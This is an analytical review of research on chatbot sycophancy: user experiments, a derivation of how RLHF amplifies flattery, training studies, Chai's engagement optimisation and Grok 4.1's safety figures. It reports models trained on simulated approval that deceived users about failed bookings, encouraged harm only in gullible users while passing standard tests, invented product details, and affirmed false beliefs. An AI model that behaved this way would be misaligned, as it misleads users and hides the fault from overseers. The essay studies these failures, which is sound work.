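Cheng and colleagues tested 11 commercial and open models on 2,000 posts that the Reddit forum had condemned, and on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users at about the same rate as leading commercial ones. The live experiment therefore compared a chatbot much like those people can already use to one far more critical than any company sells.

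### A chatbot that agrees a little more

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each person ten tasks drawn from a set of 30, most of which are standard in experimental economics. Participants divided money with a stranger, split savings between a bank account and a share fund, forecast a company's earnings or estimated a tax bill. In most tasks, their choices affected their pay.

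For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone, after talking to a baseline chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one. Everyone went through all three conditions several times, in random order. The baseline prompt asked for short, friendly replies in the style of ChatGPT. The more sycophantic prompt added one sentence: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." The conversations averaged three minutes, with half using GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2.

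The added sentence raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the way the participant was already leaning, from 62% in the baseline version to 77% in the more sycophantic version. To measure this, Conlon and Schwardmann had another language model list the arguments the chatbot raised in each conversation, and they checked its judgements against human raters. The more sycophantic chatbot told one participant who leaned toward taking on fewer paid counting jobs that this was sensible and that they should trust their instinct, and it offered no counterarguments. The baseline chatbot warned a participant who leaned toward more jobs that repetitive work can drag.

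After each chat, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it was, from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and one of these choices took effect for a random 1% of participants.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
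| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Would choose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The drops are tiny, and the one in repeat choice falls just short of the usual standard for significance. More importantly, the data exclude any sizeable gain in repeat choice: the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −3.1 to +0.1. If the extra flattery had won users at anything like the rate Cheng and colleagues' results might suggest, this experiment would have detected it.

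Participants may have liked the more sycophantic chatbot less because it helped them less. Talking to the baseline version moved people's choices about a tenth of a standard deviation away from their initial leaning, and made their answers more accurate where a right answer existed. The more sycophantic version had almost no effect on choices, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further the way they were leaning. People who used the more sycophantic version were surer of their decisions than those who used the baseline, but rated it slightly less useful.

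### A preferred level

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users have a preferred level of sycophancy, which economists call a bliss point, and that existing models may already be close to it. Some agreement is pleasant and encouraging, but too much deprives the user of useful information. They don't claim that people dislike sycophancy. They also ran their opening messages through 54 other models and found that the baseline chatbot was fairly typical of commercial models.

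This reading fits Cheng and colleagues' results better than either paper suggests. Their live-chat participants preferred a chatbot that flattered about as much as those on the market to one that flattered far less, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred one at about the market's level to one that flattered more. Both results would fit a preference that rises with flattery up to about the market's level and then falls, even though the two experiments seem to disagree about whether people like flattery.

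The top of the hill is harder to find. Suppose that liking falls away evenly on both sides of a preferred level s*, with s the share of the chatbot's arguments that support the user:

liking = c − k(s − s*)²

Here c is the liking at the preferred level, s*, and k is how quickly liking falls away from that level. Participants liked 62% better than 77%, so s* must be below the midpoint, 69.5%. The experiment sets no lower limit, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than their baseline. The preferred level could be 65% or 50%. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot doesn't narrow this down much, since it was so much less sycophantic than the chatbots on the market that people could dislike it and still prefer one a good deal more critical than ChatGPT. The most helpful experiment would be a cheap one that reverses the sentence in the prompt, so that the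 chatbot gently tests the user's reasons.

When users have a preferred level of agreement, A/B tests favour more agreement in a blunt model and less in a gushing one. Biologists call this kind of selection stabilising. If users always wanted more agreement, each test would favour the more agreeable candidate and models would keep getting more agreeable. Near the preferred level the pressure is weak, because a small change in either direction hardly affects how much people like the product.

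The level of sycophancy that users prefer may still harm them. The baseline chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot, which was no more agreeable than chatbots on the market, left people less willing to apologise. A company that cut sycophancy well below the preferred level would lower its own ratings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the baseline chatbot was sycophantic and still improved people's decisions, which is a good reason not to assume that the harm is general.

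### Agreement that doesn't look like flattery

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated agreement from praise, which the experiments described so far had combined. Their 224 participants each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two chatbots paid compliments and two kept a neutral tone. Within each pair, one shifted its position to match the participant's and the other gave a balanced view throughout.

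In Sun and Wang's experiment, compliments alone raised trust in a chatbot, apparently because they made it feel more like a person. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, shifting toward the participant's opinion also raised trust and made the chatbot seem more authentic. But when a chatbot both complimented participants and shifted toward their opinions, they found it less authentic and trusted it less. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought, while two together make them suspect that the chatbot is trying to influence them.

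The experiment had only about 56 people per version, so it could not reliably detect differences between two versions smaller than about half a standard deviation, and the combined effect would have to be even larger to be detected. It also covered only one topic, which few people take personally. But the pattern matches what happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, when users mocked its gushing and seem to have minded the milder agreement of earlier versions much less. If this pattern holds, users' reactions would eliminate compliments but not agreement.

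A larger study of political conversations, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It found that short chats with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, reports that the study had about 3,000 participants across three experiments, and that chatbots prompted to disagree reduced both people's enjoyment and their wish to use them again. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

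Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but that their attitudes shifted because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattering language did. A company that removed the one-sided facts and kept the warmth might therefore reduce users' enjoyment very little, though this may not hold for other subjects. But users who mistake a one-sided answer for a fair one would have little reason to ask for the change or give the answer a thumbs-down.

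Some users notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit community, dating from the second half of 2025. They found people testing the chatbot. One person running a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, which it approved. Others pretended to be someone else, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini. Many wrote custom instructions to make ChatGPT blunter, and one described screaming inside when told that a technical question was beautiful.

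Noshin and colleagues also describe users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who sought affirmation from the chatbot and said it helped them. Others in the same threads worried that these users would become dependent. By the researchers' keyword counts, serious concern about sycophancy appeared in about 9.5% of the discussion and addiction in about 1.4%.

These percentages come from searching a community of enthusiasts for 73 words chosen for their closeness to "sycophancy", so they don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. People's impressions are also not always accurate. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as far too agreeable, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's account. The study is useful here because it shows that people prefer different levels of agreement. An average like Conlon and Schwardmann's can stay flat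 while some users want much more agreement and others would pay to be rid of it.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison probably explains most of the disagreement between the two large experiments, but they also differ in several other ways.

The experiments covered very different subjects. Someone dividing three dollars with a stranger has much less pride at stake than someone who has just described how they treated a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a larger effect when identity or ego is involved. The chatbot's effect on choices was no different in their moral tasks than in the others, but none of the moral tasks concerned anything the participant had done. When participants could choose which tasks to discuss with an AI, they chose complex problems and problems with a correct answer more often, and moral ones less often. The level of sycophancy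 people prefer for tax calculations may be well below the level they prefer when discussing heartbreak.

The manipulations also differed in strength. One added sentence changed the share of supporting arguments by 15 points, which a user could easily miss in a three-minute chat with two-sentence replies. Cheng and colleagues prompted the chatbot to side outright with or against the user. If people simply want more agreement, a weaker manipulation should produce a smaller effect in the same direction, but the effect here was slightly negative on all three measures.

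The experiments also differed in whether participants could compare versions. Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants used one version and never learned that there was another. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven conversations, some with each version, and knew that the chatbots might differ in style. People who have just used a more helpful chatbot may be better at spotting one whose answers lack substance. ChatGPT's A/B tests are more like Cheng and colleagues' experiment, since a user normally sees one version for days, and people who cannot compare versions may rate flattery more highly.

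Incentives are probably the least important factor in the difference. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they would do, while Conlon and Schwardmann let them choose, but the choice affected one later conversation for one participant in a hundred, which is a weak incentive. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the unpaid ratings also fell along with the choices, so people's stated opinions agreed with their decisions.

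None of these experiments tracked participants beyond a single session. This is the largest gap, because retention depends on whether people tire of agreement or come to rely on it.

### Set against the April update

HH doesn't fit easily with the idea that users have a preferred level of flattery. It flattered people more than the version before it, but OpenAI's test users liked it better and came back more often. If GPT-4o was already near the preferred level in March 2025, test users should have preferred the earlier version.

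People using ChatGPT in their own lives may prefer more flattery than paid participants with a problem to solve. Cheng and colleagues' results and the Chatbot Arena votes on moral questions both give this some support. Alternatively, HH may have won because of its other changes rather than its flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's figures show how easily that could happen. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised the share of people who would choose the same chatbot again by 5.6 points, nearly four times as much as the added sycophancy lowered it. If the two effects simply add, a company that released the better model with the more flattering prompt would still have raised that share by about four points, and its A/B test results would have favoured the launch.

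## Experiments that train models on approval

Even a slight preference for agreement among users, like those in the experiments on users, can give a model a strong disposition to agree once a company trains on it. Several teams have deliberately trained models on approval, mostly from simulated people, and then measured what else changed in the models.

### Why a small bias grows

A language model can answer a prompt in many ways, and each possible reply has some probability. While reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring replies, developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, so that it keeps its other abilities. If training strikes the best possible balance between score and drift, each reply ends up with this probability:

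new probability = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the reply's reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 10 and one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's by e¹, or about 2.7.

Now take any trait g that a reply can have, such as flattery, and ask how its average changes as β rises. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating shows that each reply's log-probability changes at a rate of r minus the average reward. Replies that score above average gain, and the others lose. Multiplying that rate by g and averaging over all replies gives:

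d(average g) / dβ = average of g × (r − average r) = Cov(g, r)

So the trait grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Flattery spreads if flattering replies tend to score slightly higher for any reason, even when nobody rewards flattery as such.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and derive the total change over a whole training run, Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z, where the covariance is over the starting model's replies. This is the first term of the Price equation, with replies in place of products and exp(β × r) as the factor by which each reply multiplies. The second term is zero because this kind of training changes how often the model gives each reply but not the replies themselves.

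For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, its covariance with reward is p(1 − p) × d, where p is the share of replies with the trait and d is the average reward of those replies minus the average reward of the rest. p(1 − p) is largest when half the replies have the trait and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. As Shapira and colleagues point out, training therefore has almost nothing to amplify when a model nearly always gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

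### A worked example

Suppose a company trains on a primary reward signal and a thumbs signal, with weights that add up to one. The numbers in this example are invented. Plain replies score 0 on both signals, while flattering replies score −0.3 on the primary signal and +0.1 on thumbs. At first 20% of replies flatter, so the odds of flattery are 0.25. β is 10.

If the primary signal has weight w, the reward gap between flattering and plain replies is −0.3w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 − 0.4w. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(β × gap). With a primary weight of 0.5, the gap is −0.1, so the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × e⁻¹ = 0.092, and about 8% of replies flatter. With a primary weight of 0.1, the gap is +0.06, so the odds rise to 0.25 × e^0.6 = 0.456, and about 31% of replies flatter.

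| Weight on the primary signal | Reward gap | Flattering replies at β = 10 | Flattering replies at β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.02 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | +0.02 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.1 | +0.06 | 31% | 73% |

The sign flips when the primary signal has a weight of 0.25, so that thumbs count three times as much. Lowering that weight from 0.3 to 0.2 is a modest change, and at β = 10 it raises the share of flattering replies by only six percentage points. At β = 40, the same change more than triples the share. OpenAI described a shift of this kind when it explained its thumbs reward.

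A score of +0.1 on thumbs is a negligible preference. In the standard model for learning rewards from people's choices, a gap of 0.1 means that people pick the flattering reply 52.5% of the time. Training on that signal alone at β = 10 would still double the share of flattering replies, from 20% to 40%. A 59% preference, like the one for more agreeable answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, would raise it to about 90%. These figures aren't forecasts, since companies don't publish their values of β and never train on one signal alone, but they show that a trait's win rate among users doesn't limit how common training can make it.

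Averages can also mislead. Suppose that 99 in 100 flattering replies score −0.05, one especially charming reply scores +0.5, and plain replies still score 0. Flattering replies score slightly worse than plain ones on average, so light training reduces their share, from 20% to 19% at β = 1. Stronger training, at β = 10, raises it to 34%, because the charming reply's likelihood relative to a plain reply has risen nearly 150-fold. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. A company that checked only an early, lightly trained version would conclude that training was reducing flattery.

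### Whether real preference models lean this way

The mathematics gives the direction of change only once the covariance is known. To measure the covariance, Shapira and colleagues took general-knowledge questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests and added a nudge from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer, or "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available preference models.

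On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. On the rest, the preference models favoured the correction, so optimizing for them should make the model more truthful. The researchers checked this by drawing several replies from an ordinary chatbot and keeping the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. Some agreement between the two steps was likely, because a preference model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But the prompts were sorted using replies written to order, and the pattern might not have carried over to the chatbot's own replies. The result may also explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimization increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

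A model's lean towards agreement comes from the people who rate its replies. For each prompt, the effect of training depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one, which can be negative even if they usually choose agreement. Suppose they prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair it is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, and training reduces agreement. Because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, thumbs-down clicks on outrageous flattery may protect a model quite well against this lean.

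Shapira and colleagues conjecture, as Schulman suspected of people who grade answers to their own prompts, that a rater who shares a mistake in the prompt will tend to reward answers that agree with it. They have not tested this.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such replies. In the worked example with a primary weight of 0.1, it would be 0.06, equal to the reward gap. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but they have not trained a model with their own version. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an unreliable one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Applying the penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false, so it would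 help more with questions about capital cities and medical facts than with quarrels between friends.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Each prompt has its own covariance, and a prompt can include whatever the chatbot knows about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already observed the practical consequence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta that had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, simulated users talked to it and rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings with a method that doesn't need pairs of responses to compare. A copy of the same Llama model played the users in most of the tests, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played them in the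 rest.

They built four settings, and the simulated users in each could reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a habit the user wants to indulge | Encouraged drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | Claimed that the booking had gone through, or talked the user out of the trip |
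| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Left out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's side | Agreed strongly with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one case, after failing to book a user's trip to New York, the model asked whether the user really wanted to go there in such weather.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a background for each user, which implied either that the person was gullible and relied heavily on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model being trained learned to encourage harm in those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

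The formula shows how a model can learn harmful behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. Suppose that a harmful reply scores 0.3 above a proper one with 2% of users and 0.3 below it with the other 98%, that the model can tell the groups apart, and that β is 10. If 20% of replies are harmful at first, the share rises to 83% for the susceptible users and falls to about 1% for the rest. The overall share falls from 20% to under 3%, so a company that looked only at that figure would see a large improvement.

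Williams and colleagues found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety training into each round improved the test scores but reduced the harm only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. When they asked the trained model to write out its reasoning first, it mostly justified whatever behaviour had earned high ratings.

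The researchers decided that some simulated users would approve of harmful replies and trained the model on that approval, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do the same. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harm in some settings. That seems reasonable, because people give ratings before they see the consequences and often can't see what a chatbot has done behind the scenes. The assumption that the model can recognise these users is weaker. A chatbot rarely gets a paragraph hinting that a user is gullible, but one that remembers months of conversation may not need it.

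### Winning customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write text that wins over an audience. This is closer to advertising than to training a chatbot on ratings of its own answers. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product listings, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

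A model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that the majority chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about each version. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. They used GPT-4o to check every output for harm, asking one yes-or-no question per type of harm and running each check three times.

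After training with text feedback, Llama's win rate against its original version was 55.9% in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen's win rates were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. The rates of most harms also rose. The table shows the share of outputs that GPT-4o flagged before and after this training.

| Harm | Llama | Relative change | Qwen | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
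| Sales: misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Elections: figures absent from the source | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections: populist language | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% |
| Social media: figures absent from the source | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% |

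El and Zou's abstract reports only relative changes, which make the harms look larger than they are. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is a rise of 0.32 percentage points, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Even that rise is doubtful, because it comes entirely from one of the three runs of the check. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches from each of the original and trained Llama models. The abstract also pairs the 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the Llama trained by the simpler method, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Its election figures similarly combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harm.

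Qwen's 188.6% increase is real, but it is a rise of about three percentage points from a very low start. Llama's rate fell on the same measure, though its outputs still contained more unsupported figures after training than Qwen's did. El and Zou call such figures disinformation, but their check only tests whether a post contains a number that its source does not. It catches a post that gives a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78, and misses a false claim without a number. Qwen's rate rose toward 5% and Llama's fell toward it. Perhaps this audience liked a certain number of statistics, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may have liked a certain amount of agreement, but two models are too few to tell.

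The harms also depend on who is in the audience. When the researchers replaced the characters with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and city or country), both models still won more often after training. Averaged over the models and methods, populist language rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18% in relative terms. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The best evidence of harm here is the rise in Llama's misrepresentation under text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. All three runs on the trained model had higher rates than all three on the original.

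The deception seems to have contributed little to the gain in sales. Even if every extra misleading pitch in that case had won all of its contests and would otherwise have won half, the deception would have added only 0.57 points to the win rate, and the actual gain was 7.09. More than nine-tenths of the gain must have come from something else, most likely a livelier style. A model learning to write more vivid pitches may also start inventing details. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the listing didn't mention silicone. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half while its win rate barely changed. These results look more like a side effect than the trade suggested by the word "bargain".

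El and Zou also checked one result on real people. They showed 38 paid participants, all of whom had passed attention checks, 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points and very close to the 55.9% among simulated buyers. This is better support than most simulations have. However, the significance test treats each choice as independent even though 19 people judged each pair, so it understates the uncertainty. Participants also spent no money and never received the product, so they couldn't return a case that turned out not to be silicone or leave a bad review, as real customers can.

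### Training for warmth

A company can make a model more sycophantic without training it on approval, by choosing a persona that it expects customers to like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and tested them on questions with known answers. Four were open models, including Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o. They trained the models on 3,667 real chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be warmer, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts.

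The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by the most, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The researchers then added personal remarks and mistaken beliefs to the same questions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
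| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

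The controls are unusually good. The warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often and did about equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models made about as many errors as before or fewer, so warmth probably caused the extra errors, rather than retraining in general. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

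Cheng and colleagues could vary a friendly tone separately from a sycophantic verdict because they fixed the verdict in advance, which training does not do. Kindness and agreement often come together in ordinary human writing, so a model that learns to sound kind from such writing may also learn to agree. The training recipe may also have encouraged this directly, since Ibrahim and colleagues include "validating language" in their description of warm language, along with empathy and informality. The researchers suggest that a recipe that taught warm disagreement, with examples from skilled therapists, might do better, but they have not tried it.

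### What carries over to commercial systems

The covariance result applies to models of any size, provided that training comes close to the ideal that the formula assumes. However, the published experiments use values in the formula that favour a large effect. Williams and colleagues and El and Zou trained on audience approval alone or nearly so, which corresponds to a primary weight close to zero in the worked example. Their experiments therefore show the effect of training on approval when little or nothing opposes it. How much of that effect remains in a commercial model depends on the weights the company uses. Williams and colleagues did mix in safety training, which helped little, but they didn't have a commercial developer's full set of reward signals.

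Model size probably matters too. GPT-4o was the only commercial model among the five that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, and it lost less accuracy than the open models in their side-by-side comparison. Averaged over tasks, its losses stayed under ten points whatever the user's message contained, while those of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 20 in some conditions. Error rates from small models should therefore not be expected in products. Every model in these experiments is also at least a year old, and later ones have had more training aimed at this fault.

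Simulated audiences raise a different worry, because a language model playing a buyer may simply prefer the style that language models write in, as El and Zou acknowledge. Their human check partly addresses this for sales pitches, but they ran no such check for elections or social media, and Williams and colleagues had no human ratings. Simulated people also can't learn from experience, so experiments on them don't measure whether users would return after a bad experience.

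The experiments are more persuasive about how quickly training can change a model's behaviour. Each of El and Zou's training runs made one pass through the data and took one or two hours on a single chip, and that was enough to win 56% of choices among human buyers. Williams and colleagues needed only a few rounds of ratings to undo much of a model's safety training. When a large company takes weeks or months to change a model's manner, testing and release probably account for most of that time.

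The experiments may apply more to smaller firms than to OpenAI or Google. Developers of companion apps often adapt someone else's model with the same kind of cheap fine-tuning that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Many of them have neither a reward signal for accuracy nor staff who look for flattery, so the supplier of the underlying model may be the main check. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI rejected the job on election material as unsafe but accepted those on sales and social media.

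## Tests on live users of commercial chatbots

Companies can watch what people do with a chatbot over weeks of ordinary use, which none of the outside experiments did, but they seldom publish the results. OpenAI has never released the figures from HH's A/B test, and companies that do publish such tests are usually announcing a product that did well. The published record therefore probably makes training on user feedback look more effective than it usually is.

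### Engagement as a reward signal

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers were unusually open about their goal, writing in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) that the property to optimise in a social chatbot is "their level of engagement and entertainment".

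The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on millions of past replies from the app. They labelled these replies automatically, counting a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it, or if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. When someone wrote to the chatbot, GPT-J produced four candidate replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

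For thirty days, the researchers compared three versions of the reward model with the plain chatbot, giving each to a separate group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
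| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention gains are relative increases, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If 10% of new users still used the plain chatbot after a month, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%. That is still a very large effect for a change that didn't alter the chatbot's parameters.

In the first two rows, the version that lengthened conversations most kept the fewest users of the three groups, while the version that barely lengthened them kept about twice as many extra users. Conversation length takes hours to measure and retention takes a month, so a company in a hurry will tend to select on length. Chai usually did this. It ran a retention test only on a reward model that beat the previous best on conversation length, so a model that barely lengthened conversations would normally have been rejected before its retention was tested.

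Star ratings were less useful than user behaviour for training reward models. Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the rated replies got four. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The one designed to favour four-star replies had no detectable effect, while those designed only to avoid the lowest-rated replies did better. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

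The researchers also estimated that ten times more user data added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. This suggests that an app with many users can learn more quickly than a small rival what keeps people talking.

This is an early paper about a small model, and it has several weaknesses. Picking the best of four replies is a much milder intervention than retraining, although it can still change a chatbot's behaviour substantially. If a fifth of GPT-J's replies flattered the user and the reward model always scored those highest, about 59% of the replies sent would be flattering (1 − 0.8⁴). The average conversation length excludes conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few enormous ones would otherwise distort it. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations ran past 500 messages and 0.1% past 5,000, so the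 measure omits the people most absorbed in the app. The text is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of one result, and the abstract reports gains in conversation length of up to 70%, although the largest in the tables is 51%.

Irvine and colleagues don't describe what the winning replies had in common, which is the main gap in their study as evidence about flattery. Those replies may have been more flattering, funnier, or more likely to end in a question. Even speed affects conversation length, which fell by 3% when the researchers delayed replies by one second.

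A later paper from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), uses the average time that each visiting user spends, and assumes that this falls off as a power of time. The ratio between a new version and the old one is then:

ratio = a × t^g

Here t is the time since the test began, a is the new version's initial advantage and g is how that advantage changes. Suppose a new version starts 20% ahead and g is −0.05. After 30 days the ratio is 1.2 × 30^(−0.05), or about 1.01, and the lead has almost gone. Anyone relying on a two-day test would have picked this version with confidence. OpenAI could have used a measure of this kind to check whether HH's lead was fading.

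### Grok 4.1: preferred, and more agreeable

The published case closest to HH is Grok 4.1, a version of the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on its website, in its apps and on the social network X. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company applied the reinforcement learning system it had built for Grok 4 to the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Because personality has no answer key, xAI used advanced reasoning models to score the replies. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it gave unannounced early builds to a growing share of users and compared them blind with the model then in service. Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of the comparisons and also reached first place on a public leaderboard.

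A win rate of 64.78% means odds of 1.84 to 1, or a lead of about 106 Elo points, three times the lead from the earlier hypothetical 55% win rate. xAI does not say how many comparisons it ran. With 10,000, the margin of error would be about one point either way, and the two decimal places would not be meaningful. xAI also does not say outright who judged the comparisons. The Decoder, in *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, assumes that users did, which is the natural reading of a test on live traffic.

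xAI illustrates the new manner with a user who writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The old Grok offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. The new one wrote about twice as much, closed with a heart, and told the user, "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." It's a kind thing to say, and Grok had no way of knowing whether it was true.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, reports the safety figures, including results on a sycophancy test that Sharma and colleagues devised. In the test, a user asks a factual question and hesitantly suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The sycophancy rate, the share of cases in which the model follows the suggestion, was 7% for Grok 4. For Grok 4.1 it was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it answered directly.

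Dishonesty rose too, though less clearly. The card uses MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. The model is also asked separately what it believes, and its answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, and Grok 4.1 lied on 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, a three-point rise could easily be chance, while a six-point rise probably isn't.

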